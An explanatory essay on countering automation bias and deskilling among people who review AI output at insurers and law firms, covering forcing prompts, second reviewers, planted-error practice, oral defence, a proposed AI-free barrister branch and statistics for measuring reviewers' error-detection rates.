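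A system can also flag something without recommending a decision. For example, it could flag that the bonnet sits higher on one side and leave the handler to decide what that means. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI system made both groups call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. The insurer would lose some speed, since the handler has to reach the decision herself, and some accuracy wherever the system's recommendations are better than her decisions.

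A less targeted method is to make reviewers give a reason before they decide. For example, a claims handler might have to type one reason the AI's estimate could be wrong before she can approve it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. The aim is to interrupt both complacency and automation bias.

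Trials of this approach have had mixed results. In earlier research described in that paper, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong, but they found the most effective prompts frustrating. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was clearest among participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

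A handler who approves 160 estimates a day and spends 15 seconds on each prompt for a reason loses 40 minutes a day. She may also start typing "photos checked" every time. An insurer could limit both problems by showing the prompt only on a random one in twenty files and on those where her own figure differs from the system's. The insurer should require a reason whether she accepts or changes the estimate, so that accepting isn't the easier choice.

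### Second reviewers and limits on speed

A second reviewer can catch what the first missed through inattention or lack of knowledge. But the same AI output may influence both reviewers. In a 2000 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directives and to miss events the automation failed to report. A second lawyer should therefore start from the client's question, without seeing the first lawyer's conclusion. No trial seems to have measured how much this helps with AI-drafted legal work.

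Firms would reserve a second search for high stakes because it is expensive. In the earlier example, the lawyer's search for omissions leaves a 0.6% chance that the opinion lacks an important ruling, an omission that would cost the client $200,000. A second search that also works 70% of the time would cost $600 and prevent an average loss of $840. But if the second lawyer uses the same database and similar search terms, she might find only 20% of what the first missed, and her search would prevent an average loss of $240. If the contract were worth ten times as much, that same search would prevent an average loss of $2,400, four times its cost.

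Limits on the number of files per hour address a different problem, which is that nobody can check properly at the speed of the Cigna doctor who denied 60,000 claims in a month. The evidence for these limits is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an AI system's prediction influenced pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own initial estimates did, and time pressure strengthened its influence. A limit removes some of that pressure, but it doesn't make the handler look at the photographs. A lower limit also requires more staff time. Approving 600 estimates a day takes 30 staff hours at 20 an hour and 50 at 12 an hour.

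### Work without AI

An American pilot may fly on instruments only if, in the previous six months, she has made six instrument approaches and practised holding patterns and following a course. Simulator practice can count. If she lets this lapse for more than six months, she has to pass a check before flying on instruments again.

A law firm could require each lawyer to answer six research questions without AI every six months, then compare the answers with the tool's. This would counter deskilling and show lawyers where the tool is weak. Lord Sales has called for training without AI, which would help juniors who have yet to develop the skill.

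No trial has tested such a rule on lawyers or insurance staff. The Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms gives some indirect support, since its doctors' unaided detection did not decline. The airline pilots' trouble with navigation suggests that the exercise must use the specific skill to be preserved. A lawyer who drafts six letters unaided practises writing, but not finding and remembering relevant rulings. If an opinion takes an hour longer without AI, six unaided opinions would add only six hours every half-year, but nobody knows whether six are enough.

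An insurer could also rotate staff through cases that the system would normally handle alone. A new handler who spent her first three months on a random sample of all claims, without AI estimates, would learn what an ordinary claim looks like. This would help new staff develop the skill in the first place, and the insurer could look for the system's mistakes in the same claims. The case for rotation rests on plausible reasoning rather than trials. Customers in the sample would wait longer for their money, and a beginner would need supervision because she would make some errors that the system wouldn't.

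Law firms have fewer ordinary cases to give juniors. In *Legal talent 2.0* (2026), the large law firm Simmons & Simmons suggests training them more like surgeons, by having them take part in complex work while an experienced lawyer explains each decision. The firm accepts that client work won't pay for all of this and compares the expense to research and development. The article has no data, and trainees could still leave for a competitor after the firm has paid to train them.

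### Planted faults and oral defence

Good AI output contains few errors, so reviewers get little practice at finding them. An insurer can provide practice by putting known errors into the AI estimates for closed claims. Handlers check the estimates and learn straight away which errors they missed. These exercises could keep experienced handlers vigilant and teach new ones what errors look like.

Experiments on visual search offer some support. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, whose volunteers had often missed rare tools, reported in 2007 that short practice sessions helped. In these sessions the tools were common and the volunteers got immediate feedback. The volunteers continued to find more of the tools when they became rare again. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Reviewing a contract differs from searching an X-ray, so the benefit for lawyers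 is uncertain.

Most of the work is in writing the faults. Changing a date takes a minute, but creating a believable omission requires someone who knows what the complete opinion would have contained. Runyon (2026), in *The missing skill in legal AI training*, reports that Lucie Allen, co-head of the legal training company Barbri, considers simulation the clearest way forward. Barbri plans to sell a simulation tool, so her view is not independent evidence.

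Runyon also describes a "judgment memo", in which a junior records where she used AI, what she questioned and how she found any errors. An AI system could write that memo too. An oral defence is harder to delegate. The junior explains to a senior lawyer, without the tool, which two cases matter most, why she left out a third and what fact would change the answer. If she can't, the senior lawyer learns that she hasn't developed a skill the polished draft suggested she had.

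Nobody seems to have tested whether oral defence keeps legal reviewers competent, but it is worth trying because it makes juniors recall what they have read. At twenty minutes a week, it takes roughly 15 hours of a senior lawyer's time per junior each year. The senior lawyer also has to know the cases, or she may miss errors in a fluent junior's answers as easily as in the draft.

### A profession in two parts

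S.I. Strong, a law professor who has practised in both the United States and England, wants to protect the skill by reorganising the profession. In England, clients usually go to a solicitor, who may ask a barrister to give an independent opinion on a difficult point of law or to represent the client in court. Strong's 2026 essay *Responsible Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Profession* proposes a similar division based on AI use. "Post-AI solicitors" would use generative AI heavily for standard work, while "post-AI barristers" would research and analyse novel or complicated questions without it.

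All students would first take the same law degree, with little or no AI. Future solicitors would then spend a year learning to use it in legal work, while future barristers learned traditional research and drafting. Regulations would require solicitors to refer some questions to barristers, who would charge more. Strong argues that clients overall would not pay more, because most matters would never need a barrister and others would need one only for a single point.

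The proposal would keep a group of lawyers practising every day without AI, which addresses both deskilling and failure to form a skill. No one has tried it. A divided profession can function, as it does in England, but English barristers and solicitors don't divide their work by technology. Strong concedes that students may arrive at law school already dependent on AI, and that lawyers may resist the change merely because they prefer what they know.

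Referral is a more serious difficulty, because the people who most need the barrister's skill may not realise it. If the manufacturer's solicitor gets an AI draft that omits the recent appeal ruling, the law will look settled, so she will see no novel question and won't consult a barrister. The rules could address this by also sending some apparently simple matters for an independent check.

In *AI and Cognitive Laziness for Lawyers*, Dennis Crouch, a law professor who writes about patents, objects to an earlier version of the proposal, which appeared in a longer article dated May 2025 (the abstract is in Indisputably's *Stacie Strong on Artificial Intelligence and Arbitration*). He argues that it is too early for such a fundamental change because the tools will be different by the time a student finishes three years of law school. He adds that experienced lawyers have long relied on trusted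 paralegals and secretaries in a similar way, though he accepts that AI extends this reliance to much higher-level work. He would prefer "curiosity-promoting" interfaces that prompt lawyers to engage more deeply.

The point about timing is good, because a regulator can't easily undo a division of the profession. The comparison with paralegals is weaker. A paralegal who takes over a task from a lawyer keeps the skill and can teach it, but when everyone leaves the task to software, perhaps nobody keeps the skill. Crouch's interfaces resemble the forcing prompts that have had mixed results, so his alternative isn't proven either. A large firm could try Strong's idea cheaply by having one research team work without AI for two years and comparing its findings with the other teams'.

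### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Whichever measures a firm adopts, it can test its reviewers with seeded errors. Suppose ten lawyers each check an AI-drafted opinion that comes from a closed matter and contains five planted errors. If they catch 40 of the 50 errors, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. This interval assumes that the 50 results are independent. If results from the same lawyer have a correlation of 0.1, it widens to about 64% to 90%.

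The firm should also look at each kind of error separately. If the lawyers caught 29 of 30 errors of commission but only 11 of 20 errors of omission, the overall detection rate would be 80%, but the rate for omissions would be only 55%, with an interval of about 34% to 74%. That would show a problem, but the firm would need to seed more omissions to measure its size. The firm should also count false overrides in the correct parts of the drafts, since it needs both rates to work out whether review improves the result.

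An announced test mostly measures what people can do when they are paying attention. To measure what they normally do, an insurer can mix altered copies of closed claims into the daily queue and block payment on them. If handlers catch 80% of the errors in an announced test but 50% in the queue, they have the skill but aren't applying it, so the insurer should look at workload and screen design. If they catch 50% in both, they more likely need training.

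Seeded errors can mislead if they are easier to spot than real ones. A test that uses an invented case with an obviously fake name, for example, will overstate how well reviewers check. Errors the tool has actually made are better material, but a firm only knows about the ones somebody noticed, so the test will still not include the omissions that are hardest to notice.

Two independent reviewers can give an estimate of the real errors that remain. Suppose Anna and Ben separately check the same long AI-drafted report. Anna finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, and 12 of the errors are on both lists, so together they have found 23. Anna found 12 of Ben's 15 errors, or 80%. If she found 80% of all the errors, her 20 imply a total of 25:

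estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Both of them therefore missed about 2 errors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by several errors.

The calculation assumes independence, which means that an error Ben found is no easier for Anna to find than one he missed. This is often false, because some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose the report also omits ten rulings that neither of them knows. Their lists would be the same and the formula would still give 25, but the true total would be 35, and they would have missed 12 errors instead of 2. Shared training, the same database and the same AI draft all lower the estimate in this way. The estimate would be too high if Anna and Ben divided the work, so that she checked citations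 and he checked facts. If they then had only 3 errors in common, the formula would give 100.

### A small law firm and a large claims department

The right measures depend on how many files an organisation handles, how much each file matters and whether the organisation can change its own software. The table compares a ten-lawyer firm with an insurer that has 200 claims handlers. Controlled experiments support the first four measures in the table, though some of the results are mixed. The other measures are only plausible.

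| Measure | Evidence | Ten-lawyer firm | 200 claims handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view first | Laypeople: better first judgments, little measured effect on final ones | Half-hour note before opening an important draft | Own figure on larger claims |
| Linked quotations | Law students: faster and more accurate, but quotations not tested separately | Buy a tool that has them | Build them into the claims screen |
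| Prompts for reasons | Several groups: mixed results | Short checklist for court documents | Random one in twenty files |
| Practice on planted faults | Visual search: helped people find rare items | Half a day a year | One file in 100 |
| Independent second reviewer | No trial on legal or insurance work | When a mistake could cost millions | Large or disputed claims |
| Limit on files per hour | Indirect, from pathology | Unnecessary | Yes, with different limits for simple and complex claims |
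| Scheduled unaided work | Indirect, from medicine and aviation | Six research questions every six months | A few estimates each month |
| Oral defence | None found | Weekly for each junior | Occasional, for new handlers |
| Rotation through unautomated cases | Indirect, from medicine | Impractical with so few similar cases | First three months of the job |
| AI-free specialists | None found | Consult an outside specialist | A small team for unusual losses |

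Partners at a small firm know their juniors and can question them in person, which costs little and needs no software. They can't measure much, since fifty planted errors a year would barely be enough to tell a good result from a mediocre one. A bar association could collect closed files with planted errors for many small firms to use, and pool the results.

The claims department can collect far more test results. If each handler checks 20 files a day, seeding one file in 100 gives 800 results a month, enough to estimate the department's detection rate to within about three percentage points. Each handler would see only about four seeded files a month, so it would take a year to learn as much about one handler as the test of ten lawyers showed about their firm.

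The department could also produce some of the missing evidence by randomly choosing half its handlers to write down their own figure first, then comparing how many seeded errors each half catches over three months. With 1,200 results in each half, and the same correlation of 0.1 between one handler's results, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points.
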